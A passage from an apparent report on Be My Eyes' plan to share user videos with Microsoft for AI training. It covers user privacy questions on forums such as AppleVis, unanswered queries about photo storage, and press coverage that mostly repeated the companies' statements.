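Only a few posts followed Wiberg's email. blindpk found the video plan interesting but considered privacy more important, and welcomed the clearer rules. blindpk still questioned why Be My Eyes needed to store the photos if the AI provider didn't, and by 17 September had sent several reminders without receiving an explanation.

Other reactions to the video plan are hard to find, which could mean that most users approved, didn't mind, or never noticed. Some confusion remained in May 2025, when Indra (2025) asked on AppleVis, in *concern with be my AI photo's privacy*, whether AI companies trained on the photos. Be My Eyes may now own AppleVis, since its privacy policy lists the site separately from "other websites, services, or companies", but the critical thread is still online.

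The press added little scrutiny. Vision Monday's *Be My Eyes Announces Collaboration with Microsoft* repeated the company's statement, and Windows Central's *Microsoft and Be My Eyes collaborate* mentioned general worries about AI and privacy and then repeated the companies' assurances. In late 2024, Jonathan Mosen interviewed Mike Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, on *Access On*, a podcast of the National Federation of the Blind. In the part about the company's other partnerships, Mosen asked whether the one with Hilton might excuse the hotel chain from fixing inaccessible touch screens in its rooms, but they did not discuss the Microsoft videos.
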